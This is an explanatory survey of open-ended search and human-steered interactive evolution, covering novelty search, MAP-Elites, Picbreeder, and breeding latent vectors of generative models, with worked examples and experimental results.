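# Steering open-ended search with human preference feedback

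## Open-ended search and what it means to steer it

Open-ended search is computation that keeps producing new and meaningful things and has no fixed goal. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds in the hope of matching the steady inventiveness of biological evolution. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term more broadly, to include algorithms that don't imitate evolution. Researchers call anything such a search produces an artifact, whether it is an image, a robot's way of walking, a program or a proof.

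Most of these systems keep an archive of past artifacts and make new ones by altering those in the archive. A few archived artifacts, called stepping stones, turn out to lead to later and often quite different discoveries. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which artifacts will become stepping stones.

Steering means using human judgments to influence where the search goes next. The judgments may come directly from a person or from a model trained to predict what people would choose. A search for images, for example, needs steering because almost none of the images a computer could generate look like anything. Woolley and Stanley (2012) call the set of possible images a "vast desert" in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*.

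### Searching toward a goal, and searching for novelty

Ordinary optimization starts from a stated objective. An evolutionary algorithm, the method behind most of the early work, gives each candidate in a population a fitness score for how close it comes to the objective. The fittest candidates reproduce with small random changes (mutations), and the cycle repeats. This works well as long as each step toward a solution also raises fitness.

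Rewarding progress toward an objective often fails to reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart seems right but achieves nothing, and pushing them together seems wrong but frees them. They call an objective deceptive when following it leads the search into a dead end. They evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze, giving higher fitness to networks whose robot finished nearer the goal. In the harder of their two mazes, some blind alleys ran close to the goal, and the real route passed through areas of much lower fitness. The goal-driven search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4.

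Novelty search, their alternative, drops the objective and rewards difference from what the search has already found. It needs a way to describe behavior (in the maze, the spot where the robot ends up) and a distance between two behaviors. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ among the current population and the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

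A large value means that few earlier candidates behaved similarly, so $x$ is likely to become a parent. If the value exceeds a set threshold, $x$ also enters the archive permanently, which discourages the search from returning to behaviors it has already found. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop. With the same evolutionary algorithm and settings, novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

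Novelty search differs from exhaustive search because many different networks produce the same behavior, and the simple behaviors run out. Lehman and Stanley describe a two-legged robot learning to walk. A goal-driven search might favor whichever robot falls farthest forward, which probably leads nowhere. Novelty search favors new ways of falling, and once those are used up, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

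Novelty search has clear limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could leave the maze, and every new location outside it counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-driven search. In another variant, they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which grouped together robots in quite separate corridors, and the success rate on the enclosed maze fell to 11 of 40. Novelty search therefore does depend on human knowledge of the problem, which enters through the choice of what to measure.

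### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

Novelty search ignores how well candidates perform. Quality diversity (QD) restores performance as a criterion without returning to a single goal. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define its aim as a collection that is as diverse as possible, with each member performing as well as possible for its kind. Candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so the collection keeps the best candidate from each region of the space, even where performance is mediocre.

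The simplest QD algorithm, and one that many later systems build on, is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user first chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, and every possible robot belongs to exactly one cell of it. The program then works as follows:

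1. It generates some random candidates, measures them, and places each in its cell. Where several land in the same cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the artifact there. (It can also combine two parents.)
3. It measures the copy's performance and its features, which determine the cell where the copy belongs.
4. If that cell is empty, or if the copy outperforms the occupant, the copy moves in and the program deletes any previous occupant. Otherwise the program deletes the copy.
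5. It goes back to step 2 until time or computing budget runs out.

Two numbers summarize the state of the archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an artifact. The QD score adds up the performance of the best artifact in every cell, with an empty cell counting as zero:

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{s} Q_i$$

where $s$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ the best performance so far in cell $i$. Take a grid of four cells, with speed on a scale from 0 to 1:

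| Event | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy | QD score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting archive | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty | 0.7 | 2.0 | 75% |
| A short, heavy newcomer scores 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | empty | 0.7 | 2.1 | 75% |
| A tall, light newcomer scores 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 100% |

The tall, light robot is the slowest in the archive and lowers the average speed from 0.70 to about 0.58, yet it adds more to the QD score than the newcomer that scored 0.5. A short, light robot scoring 0.8 would be faster than the robots in the other three cells, but the program would delete it because its cell already holds one that scored 0.9. An optimizer would discard the tall, light robot and keep the short, light one.

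The slow robot may be worth keeping as a stepping stone. Mouret and Clune point out that mutating the solution in one cell can produce a good solution for a distant cell, and they cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than a separate search for each cell did. They also warn that some cells may never be filled, since physics may rule out a robot of a given height and weight, so coverage below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed. Real grids are much larger than four cells. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, use 2,500 cells and test 200,000 candidates in each run.

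Full coverage can also hide poor quality. In one of Pugh and colleagues' mazes, three runs of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a maximum QD score of 1,024,000. Many cells held robots that never got out of the first trap.

The same experiments show a risk in steering by defining diversity, because the differences that interest people can be a poor guide for the search meant to find them. Pugh and colleagues wanted robots that differed in the directions they faced along the way. When that measure alone drove the search, it nearly always failed on their hardest maze. Only one such variant ever reached the goal, with two solutions across 20 runs. Searches driven by the robots' final positions did better, even when the researchers scored the results by diversity of direction. Using both measures at once was the most dependable choice across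 the three mazes.

### A definition that needs an observer

A fixed grid eventually runs out of room for surprises. Once every reachable cell holds the best artifact it can, MAP-Elites has nothing left to do, so one may ask whether it counts as open-ended at all. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal test. A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$ and an observer watches. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer has some model of what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that model when it predicts a later artifact $X_T$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions. One is novelty:

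$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$. However hard some later artifact is to predict, an even harder one follows it. The other condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An observer who has seen a longer history predicts any given artifact better. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student reading another laboratory's papers. Later papers keep surprising anyone who stopped reading years ago, but reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the next.

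A television showing random static meets only the learnability condition. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but learnability fails because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Both conditions depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which may find every design new but learn nothing from any of them, or for an alien with complete knowledge of aeronautics, which understands every design and finds none of them new. Both conditions also depend on the error measure, which determines which features of an artifact the observer cares to predict. A reader of scientific papers, for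 example, ignores the font. A system can also stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, stopped showing much novelty after about a month of training. MAP-Elites on a fixed grid would likewise be open-ended for a limited time at best.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition but note that it introduces subjectivity. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the more serious objection that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that requirement growing at a steady rate. This excludes novelty without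 improvement, but it requires a reward, and people are asked to judge pictures or music precisely because there is no agreed reward for them.

Experimental evidence supports the narrower point that novelty alone proves little. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, found that two of the settings with higher rates of novelty yielded less complex artifacts than the standard setting, and it attributed the extra novelty to noisier output.

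Open-endedness depends on the observer. If the observer who matters is human, a search stops being open-ended once people can no longer understand it, and they also lose their grounds for steering it. Hughes and colleagues base part of their safety argument on this.

### Where a person can act, and what a person can be asked

The loop of MAP-Elites shows three points at which a person can intervene.

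Step 2 picks a parent at random, but a person could choose it instead, as visitors do on Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. Judging quality also influences which artifacts reproduce, but indirectly, because performance decides which artifact holds a cell and so which one can become a parent. A person can choose parents without having a goal in mind. Woolley and Stanley had a person pick promising robots from candidates generated by novelty search, and this solved deceptive mazes with three to four times less search than novelty search alone.

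A person can also say what counts as different. Suppose the user of the four-cell grid stops caring about weight. Light and heavy short robots now share a cell, so the light one that scored 0.9 replaces the heavy one that scored 0.5, and heavy short robots disappear from the archive although nobody judged them bad. The user can set the features that define the cells by hand, or an algorithm can infer them from people's judgments, as *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes.

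A person can also veto by removing an artifact, barring it from reproducing, or halting the search. Removing the tall, heavy robot lowers the QD score from 2.3 to 1.6 and coverage back to 75%, and it also removes whatever might have descended from that robot. A veto is easier for the person than the other interventions because it only requires recognizing something that should not continue. It is also easy to undo by accident, because the next mutation that lands in the empty cell may be nearly the same robot, so a lasting veto needs a rule that also applies to later artifacts.

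Forms of human feedback differ in what the rater does and how much information each response provides. In selection, the rater sees a panel of artifacts and picks those that should go on. Picking one image out of fifteen shows that the rater preferred it to the other fourteen, but not why, or how those fourteen rank. In scoring, the rater gives a single artifact a number, which can directly replace the performance measure in MAP-Elites if raters use the scale consistently over time. Pairwise preference avoids the scale by having the rater choose the better of two artifacts. Each choice provides little information, so developers usually collect many and train a preference model on them to predict people's choices for unrated artifacts. Ding and colleagues object that the usual method maximizes an average of human preferences, which fits poorly with a search for variety.

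In a similarity judgment, the rater sees a reference artifact and two others, and says which of the two is more like the reference. This doesn't show which artifacts the rater likes, since a rater may find two pictures very different and dislike both. Similarity judgments help determine which artifacts count as different, while selections, scores and preferences help determine which ones reproduce.

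The distinction matters because of deception. A rater who answers "which is better?" supplies an objective, even if nobody has written it down, and can reject an ugly stepping stone just as a search guided by a formula can. Woolley and Stanley reply that people choosing by hand change their criteria as they go and can follow up something unexpected. That defense does not extend to a fixed preference model trained on past choices.

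## Interactive evolution: a person chooses what reproduces

Interactive evolution is an evolutionary algorithm in which a person, instead of a formula, selects the parents of each generation. The program displays a set of artifacts, the person picks the ones they like, and the program mutates or combines those to make the next set. Dog breeders work in much the same way. The method suits problems where people can recognize a good result but can't write down what makes it good.

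### From biomorphs to user fatigue

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. To illustrate how evolution works, he wrote Biomorphs, a program that drew simple figures from a set of genes and let the user breed them. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, applied the method to images in 1991 and later set up museum exhibits where visitors chose which pictures would reproduce. By 2001, when Hideyuki Takagi surveyed the field, researchers had tried interactive evolution on music, industrial design, police sketches of suspects and the correction of distorted speech.

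Takagi estimated that a normal run lasts only 10 to 20 generations, and Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) take this figure as their starting point in *Picbreeder*. Runs are short because of user fatigue. A person has to look over every candidate in every generation and may lose patience before seeing anything of interest. With 15 images on the screen, 20 generations amount to 300 images, while an algorithm that scores its own candidates can work through millions. Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of judgments each person must make. Picbreeder spread the judgments over many people and let each of them start where someone else had stopped.

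### How Picbreeder worked

Kenneth Stanley and his students at the University of Central Florida opened the Picbreeder website on August 1, 2007. A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture, one pixel at a time. For the pixel at position $(x, y)$, with the center of the image at $(0,0)$, the network computes a color:

$$(h, s, b) = f(x, y, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

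Here $h$, $s$ and $b$ are hue, saturation and brightness, and $d$ is the distance from the center. Running the network at every pixel produces the whole picture. Inside the network, each node adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights of the connections, and applies a simple function $\phi_j$ to the sum:

$$a_j = \phi_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

In Picbreeder, $\phi_j$ could be a sine, a cosine, a Gaussian (a bell curve), a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or the identity, which leaves the sum unchanged. These functions build regularity into the pictures. A Gaussian of $x$ has the same value at equal distances left and right of the center, so any part of the picture that depends on $x$ only through that node has mirror symmetry. A sine produces repeating stripes. Adding a little of the raw $x$ makes the symmetry imperfect, as in a real face.

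The pictures evolve through an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). It starts from very small networks, which in Picbreeder had one hidden node and five connections. Mutations change the weights and occasionally add a node or a connection. Each addition gives the picture a new way to vary and builds on patterns from earlier generations. If an early node makes the picture symmetric, nodes downstream of it tend to produce symmetric details. By 2010 the average published picture came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

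A user saw 15 pictures, selected one to 14 of them as parents, and pressed a button to get the next 15. They could go back a generation, ask for a fresh set of offspring, or adjust the size of the mutations. When they liked a picture, they published it with a few descriptive tags, and other users could rate it. The front page showed the top-rated and most-branched pictures, along with eight random ones so that users might still breed from unpopular pictures.

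The site's main innovation was branching, which let a user start a new line of search from an artifact someone else had published. The program gave the new user a copy of the picture's network and left the original in place, so two people who wanted different things from the same picture could each evolve it in their own direction without having to outvote the other.

By August 2010 users had published over 7,500 pictures, based on more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of the pictures descended from another published picture. Half of the pictures took 11 generations or fewer in the session that produced them, so individual users were probably tiring about as quickly as Takagi had reported. But users built on each other's pictures, and the median published picture had 135 generations behind it, counting all its ancestors. The surviving record contains 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.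 *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) dates it from 2008 to about 2016.

### The alien that became a car

One of these pictures is a car, and its history has shaped much of the thinking about open-ended search. In 2007 Stanley came across an alien face that another user had evolved, and he began breeding it to get more alien faces. After some generations the eyes happened to move down and started to look like wheels, so he changed course and evolved a sports car. He told the story in his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, and to a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019).

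Stanley argues that he could not have found the car by looking for one, because someone trying to breed a car would have passed over the alien, which doesn't look like a car. He also says he would not have evolved the alien himself, so the discovery needed someone with different interests. When he traced the ancestry of other striking pictures, he found that nearly all came from something that looked completely different. The ancestors of a well-known picture of a skull, for instance, look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. These observations led to novelty search.

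### Looking for the same pictures on purpose

If Stanley is right, a search that aims at a Picbreeder picture from the start should struggle to find it. Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* by taking six published pictures as targets and replacing the human user with a formula. They used Picbreeder's own software for the networks and mutations, so a failure could not be due to an algorithm or encoding that was incapable of producing the pictures.

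The formula compared each candidate with the target on a set of features: the gray level of each pixel, at 128 by 128 pixels, and the change between neighboring pixels. For a candidate feature $c_i$ and the matching target feature $t_i$, the difference was

$$d(c_i, t_i) = 1 - e^{-5|c_i - t_i|}$$

and the fitness of the candidate was one minus the square of the average difference:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c_i, t_i)\right)^2$$

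A perfect copy scores 1. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it passed 0.75, a threshold they checked by looking at the pictures that scored above it. They did 20 runs per target, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15, and stopped each run after 30,000 generations.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Mean generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections when successful | Connections on Picbreeder |
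|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | none | 5 | none | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | none | 90 | none | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | none | 74 | none | 57 |

The gap is even larger in candidates tested than in generations. Each failed run that targeted the skull tested up to 4.5 million candidates, while the 74 generations that led to the original skull contained 1,110 pictures.

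Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deception. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a formula that rewards resemblance discards them. They argue that a better formula for comparing pictures would make matters worse, because it would penalize those ancestors more reliably. When they supplied the correct network structure for the Simple picture and left only its five weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which supports the claim that their own formula was at least usable.

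They also conclude that objectives damage the networks themselves. On the two easiest targets, successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals. They attribute this to a search that improves the match one patch at a time. The evidence for this damage is narrower than the evidence of failure, because it comes from 26 successful runs, 25 of them on the two easiest targets. The networks they show from failed skull runs have 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original, so those searches seem never to have built up enough structure to draw a skull.

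The experiment leaves open whether the problem is having a target at all or keeping only the candidates that resemble it. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) applied MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm, to the same task of matching pictures that users had evolved. They measured performance by similarity to the target, but a picture that matched poorly could still survive in a cell of its own. They found that this far outperformed ordinary objective-based search.

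No person selected anything in that experiment, and the program had a goal throughout. So a search with a target can still find these pictures if it also protects candidates that don't resemble the target. It is less clear how much credit quality diversity in particular deserves. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that most studies compare it with single-objective search, and few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives or several solutions at once.

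### The same skull with different wiring

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can also reproduce the skull. It adjusts all of a network's weights together, in small steps that reduce the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the evolved network in regular layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it to give the right color at every pixel. The resulting image looks identical to the original. Training failed only on the irregular networks that NEAT had grown. A goal-directed method can therefore find the skull quite easily if someone gives it a suitable network.

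Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks draw the same picture. A CPPN computes a value for every pixel, so the activity of each node can also be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, mirror symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate nodes correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. Kumar and colleagues call this a unified factored representation because the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. In the trained network, the picture seems to become symmetric only at the final layer. The earlier layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns, which they call a fractured entangled representation.

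This contrast matters for further search. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a viewer. A mutated copy of the Picbreeder network is therefore likely to draw another plausible face, which evolution can build on. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples that showed each network at its best, but they also published the complete set. They found the same contrast when they varied many weights at once in random directions, which makes it less likely that the trained network is also orderly in a way that single-weight changes didn't reveal.

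They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face appeared before the skull, so later generations inherited these regularities. Users may favor symmetry early on because people tend to find it attractive. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, with no pressure to establish symmetry first.

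This account is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The evolved network grew from a small one through mutation and human choice, while the trained network started at full size with random weights and had a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much NEAT's gradual growth contributed. They suspect that the lack of an objective matters more, because Woolley and Stanley also got bloated networks when they used NEAT with a target. Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures in depth (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), though they cite an earlier finding by Huizinga and colleagues that orderly networks are common on Picbreeder.

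Follow-up work suggests that the orderly structure is useful and that human choice is only one way to get it. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of a picture and then to restore it, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The damage was substantially smaller in the Picbreeder networks than in networks trained from scratch with gradient descent. This advantage depends on changes that fit how the network already organizes the picture, such as opening the skull's mouth.

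Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, got more orderly networks from gradient descent without a person selecting anything during training. They trained a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. They conclude that an open-ended search may not be necessary to get orderly networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that orderly features also depend on the network's layout, and emerge only within a limited range of depths and connection densities.

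### What the people contributed

Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, but its users often did, which complicates the lesson its admirers often draw, that people without a goal find what goal-directed search misses. Stanley wanted more alien faces when he picked the alien, and his willingness to drop that aim made the car possible. Advice on a Picbreeder site encourages some planning, suggesting that a pair of binoculars might be a good seed for a face because the circles can become eyes. Woolley and Stanley report that users who insisted on a particular image, such as a flower or a butterfly, usually failed, while novices with no fixed expectation often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. The two groups were working to different standards, though, because many more pictures count as appealing than as a particular image.

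The encoding explains much of this result. There are roughly $10^{1{,}444{,}944}$ possible full-color pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, nearly all of them noise. CPPNs greatly reduce the noise, and their symmetric functions make faces and animals comparatively easy to reach, which may be why "Face", "Eye" and "Alien" are among the most common tags. *Limbomorphs* (2026) presents Gifbreeder, a site that relies on the same property to evolve short animations by adding time to the network's inputs. However, the encoding can't explain all of the result. When Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs by random selection for about as many generations as the published pictures had taken, the results had visible structure but resembled nothing familiar. The encoding also can't explain the failures that Woolley and Stanley observed, because their searches used the same encoding as the users.

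The closest thing to a test of branching is the Living Image Project, an earlier website that also used human choice to evolve CPPNs with NEAT. Visitors voted on a single shared population, and each new generation required 300 votes. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, the project had completed 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues say it struggled to reach recognizable forms because voters could not coordinate. The sites differed in other ways, such as their interfaces and audiences, so this evidence is only suggestive.

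Branching gave Picbreeder much longer lineages, but longer lineages were only weakly correlated with higher ratings (0.088). Secretan and colleagues stress that 98% of the top-rated pictures took more than the 20 generations one user can usually manage. This is weak evidence that longer lineages produce better pictures, because top-rated pictures had about 154 generations behind them on average, compared with about 151 for published pictures in general.

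Variety seems to be the more important benefit. Most top-rated pictures descended from parents that were not themselves top-rated, so a site that kept only its favorites would have missed many of them. The results of Gaier and colleagues indicate that an archive can preserve this variety without any people.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the argument, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that already existed. Any order of a shuffled deck is easy to produce once and nearly impossible to produce again, but this doesn't make shuffling without a goal a better way to arrange cards. Their Simple target was a first-generation picture from a minimal random network, so human taste did almost nothing to create it, yet the goal-driven search missed it in 6 of 20 runs. Woolley and Stanley themselves remark that a person would find it virtually impossible to re-evolve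 the skull from scratch.

The ancestry stories have a similar weakness. Every lineage on the site began with a very simple pattern, so every recognizable picture has ancestors that look nothing like it, whether or not those ancestors were especially good stepping stones. Tracing a car back to an alien also leaves out the aliens that led nowhere. The published statistics omit sessions that users abandoned, so it is impossible to calculate how often undirected breeding succeeded.

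Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this objection. They reply that we need to explain Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures, and that we should judge a search by the diversity of its discoveries. That standard is reasonable, but a search for one particular picture does worse on it almost by definition. A fairer comparison would set many targets in advance and count how many each method reaches with the same number of candidates.

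Earle and colleagues, who reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users, provide something close to such a measure. They used an AI model to estimate how closely the pictures in an archive matched each name in a list of 1,824 everyday objects, which doesn't depend on what anyone bred. The human archive scored 0.089. An archive made with the same encoding, but with every selection, branching and publishing decision made at random, scored 0.080. The human pictures also covered a wider range of appearances (0.681 against 0.612) and of subjects, as judged from AI-written captions (0.730 against 0.692).

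This is the clearest evidence that human taste contributed something beyond the encoding and the archive. The size of the contribution is hard to interpret, because the scores depend on how AI models measure resemblance and have no natural scale. Earle and colleagues see a larger difference by eye, and describe the human pictures as more evocative and refined. The human archive also came from a single history and a small community. By 2010 the site had received over 85,000 visits but had only about 500 registered users, and the ten who published the most had produced more than half of the top-rated pictures.

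## Interactive evolution in the latent spaces of generative models

Picbreeder's users started from simple patterns and often needed many generations to reach a recognizable picture. Generative models, which learn from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, can avoid this. Such a model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The space of all these vectors is the model's latent space. A person can breed the vectors without changing the model.

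### Why the first generation is already recognizable

The early systems used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Because every training step uses new random vectors, the generator learns to make a convincing image from almost any vector it is likely to receive. A generator trained on photographs of shoes produces something like a shoe for nearly every point in its latent space.

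Picbreeder evolves the image-drawing network itself, and the small random networks it starts from produce images with little in them. Earle and colleagues, who copied these starting networks when they reran Picbreeder, note that the design biases the first images toward color gradients. A trained GAN already has much of the image structure that Picbreeder's users built up through selection.

*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin et al., 2018) was the first work to have people breed latent vectors this way. The method also relies on the smoothness of the latent space. Similar vectors very likely produce similar images, so small mutations make small changes. A vector halfway between two others, if they are not too far apart, tends to produce an image with features of both, so crossover can combine features from two parents.

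### Deep Interactive Evolution step by step

Bontrager and colleagues trained separate generators on faces, shoes and chairs, each with only 20 latent numbers as input. The user picks one of these domains, and the program then works as follows:

1. It draws 20 latent vectors at random. Each of their 20 numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The generator turns the vectors into 20 images, and the program displays them all.
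3. The user selects the images with desirable traits and sets the mutation strength with a slider that runs from 0 to 1.
4. The selected vectors go into the next generation. The program fills most of the remaining places by crossover, which combines two randomly chosen vectors from the selection.
5. Each selected vector and each child has a 50% chance of mutation.
6. Two fresh random vectors complete the new generation, and the program returns to step 2.

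If the user selects three images, the next screen shows those three (possibly mutated), 15 children and two unrelated new images. The unrelated images keep introducing features that the selected images lack.

For parents $a$ and $b$, crossover sets each number $c_i$ of the child to either $a_i$ or $b_i$ with equal probability. Mutation then adds random noise to the whole vector:

$$z = c + m\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

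Here $m$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and $\sigma$ is the slider setting. One round might look like this with vectors of four numbers and the slider at 0.5:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Parent B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Source of the child's number | A | B | B | A |
| Child after crossover | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Noise | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
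| Child after mutation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the slider at 1, the same random draws would be twice as large, and the child would be (1.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9). Its second number, inherited from B, would be closer to A's. At 0, the child would be the result of crossover alone. Two parents with 20 numbers each can produce about a million different children before any mutation.

Single numbers in a latent vector don't correspond neatly to single traits such as hair or face shape, so crossover sometimes gives unexpected results. But Bontrager and colleagues found that it does combine features of two images in practice.

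The numbers in a latent vector start with a variance of 1, and each mutation increases it. With the slider at 0.5, the variance along a line of descent grows by 0.125 per generation on average, so it would reach 2.25 after ten generations if selection did not counteract it. Such vectors were rare in the generator's training, and Bontrager and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why images became more distorted the longer people evolved them.

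### Recreating a shoe and a face

To test how much control this gives, Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to recreate specific images. After practicing by evolving a chair, the volunteers chose a target from a list of shoes the system had generated, and then a photograph of a face, either in the public domain or their own. They had to spend at least ten generations on each target.

The volunteers rated their success on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many found their shoe within a few generations and then saw nearly identical shoes for the rest of the run. With faces, they usually matched only a few characteristics, but they kept making progress. When they later picked their favorite from a shuffled set of everything they had selected, the favorite face came 79% of the way through the run on average, compared with 56% for the favorite shoe. The runs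 averaged 12.7 generations, so the study does not show how much further the faces would have improved with more.

More than half of the volunteers kept separate images for separate traits, such as a hairstyle and a face profile, and tried to merge them later. A quarter picked whatever looked most like the target overall. Some enjoyed the unpredictability, while others wanted more control. The most common requests were a way to protect the best image from mutation and a button for a new batch of random images.

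The gap between shoes and faces is hard to interpret. The shoe targets came from the generator itself, so a vector existed for each, but the face generator may not have been able to produce every target photograph. Faces are also harder because people notice small differences between them. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell how well someone would do by browsing random shoes for the same amount of time. The results do suggest that searching for a particular picture, which often failed on Picbreeder, is more feasible when every candidate is already the right kind of image. Bontrager and colleagues did not test exploration without a target, although some volunteers were tempted to abandon theirs and follow whatever looked interesting.

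### Five raters and a generator of art

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, asked people only what they liked, without giving them a target. They trained a Creative Adversarial Network, a kind of GAN, on 81,444 artworks in 27 styles. Its discriminator also tries to name each work's style, and its generator learns to turn a latent vector of 100 numbers into an image that passes as art but is hard to assign to any one style.

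A population of 15 images evolved over 25 generations. Five participants independently rated every image from 1 to 10, and the average rating became the image's fitness, which determined its chances of becoming a parent. To mutate an image, the program tried 100 small changes to its latent vector one after another, keeping each only if it raised the score from NIMA, an aesthetic scoring model trained on photographs rated by hobby photographers. If two vectors became too similar, the program replaced one with a new random image that had gone through the same process.

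For comparison, Hall and Yaman ran the same algorithm from the same starting images with NIMA's scores in place of the human ratings. Fitness rose in both versions. They then showed pairs of images to 31 people who had not taken part in the evolution and asked which they preferred:

| Images tested | Compared with | Share of choices for the tested images |
|---|---|---|
| Best images from human-guided evolution | Random images from the generator | 60% |
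| Best images from automatic evolution | Random images from the generator | 49% |
| Random images after the automatic search | The same images before it | 51% |

As hypothesized, human guidance produced more attractive images, and the result was statistically significant. Automatic evolution and the automatic search were also expected to do so, but both results were at chance level. NIMA scores had risen steadily while people saw no improvement, which suggests caution about steering a search with a learned score from a different domain. The automatic runs had drifted toward blurry images without clear shapes.

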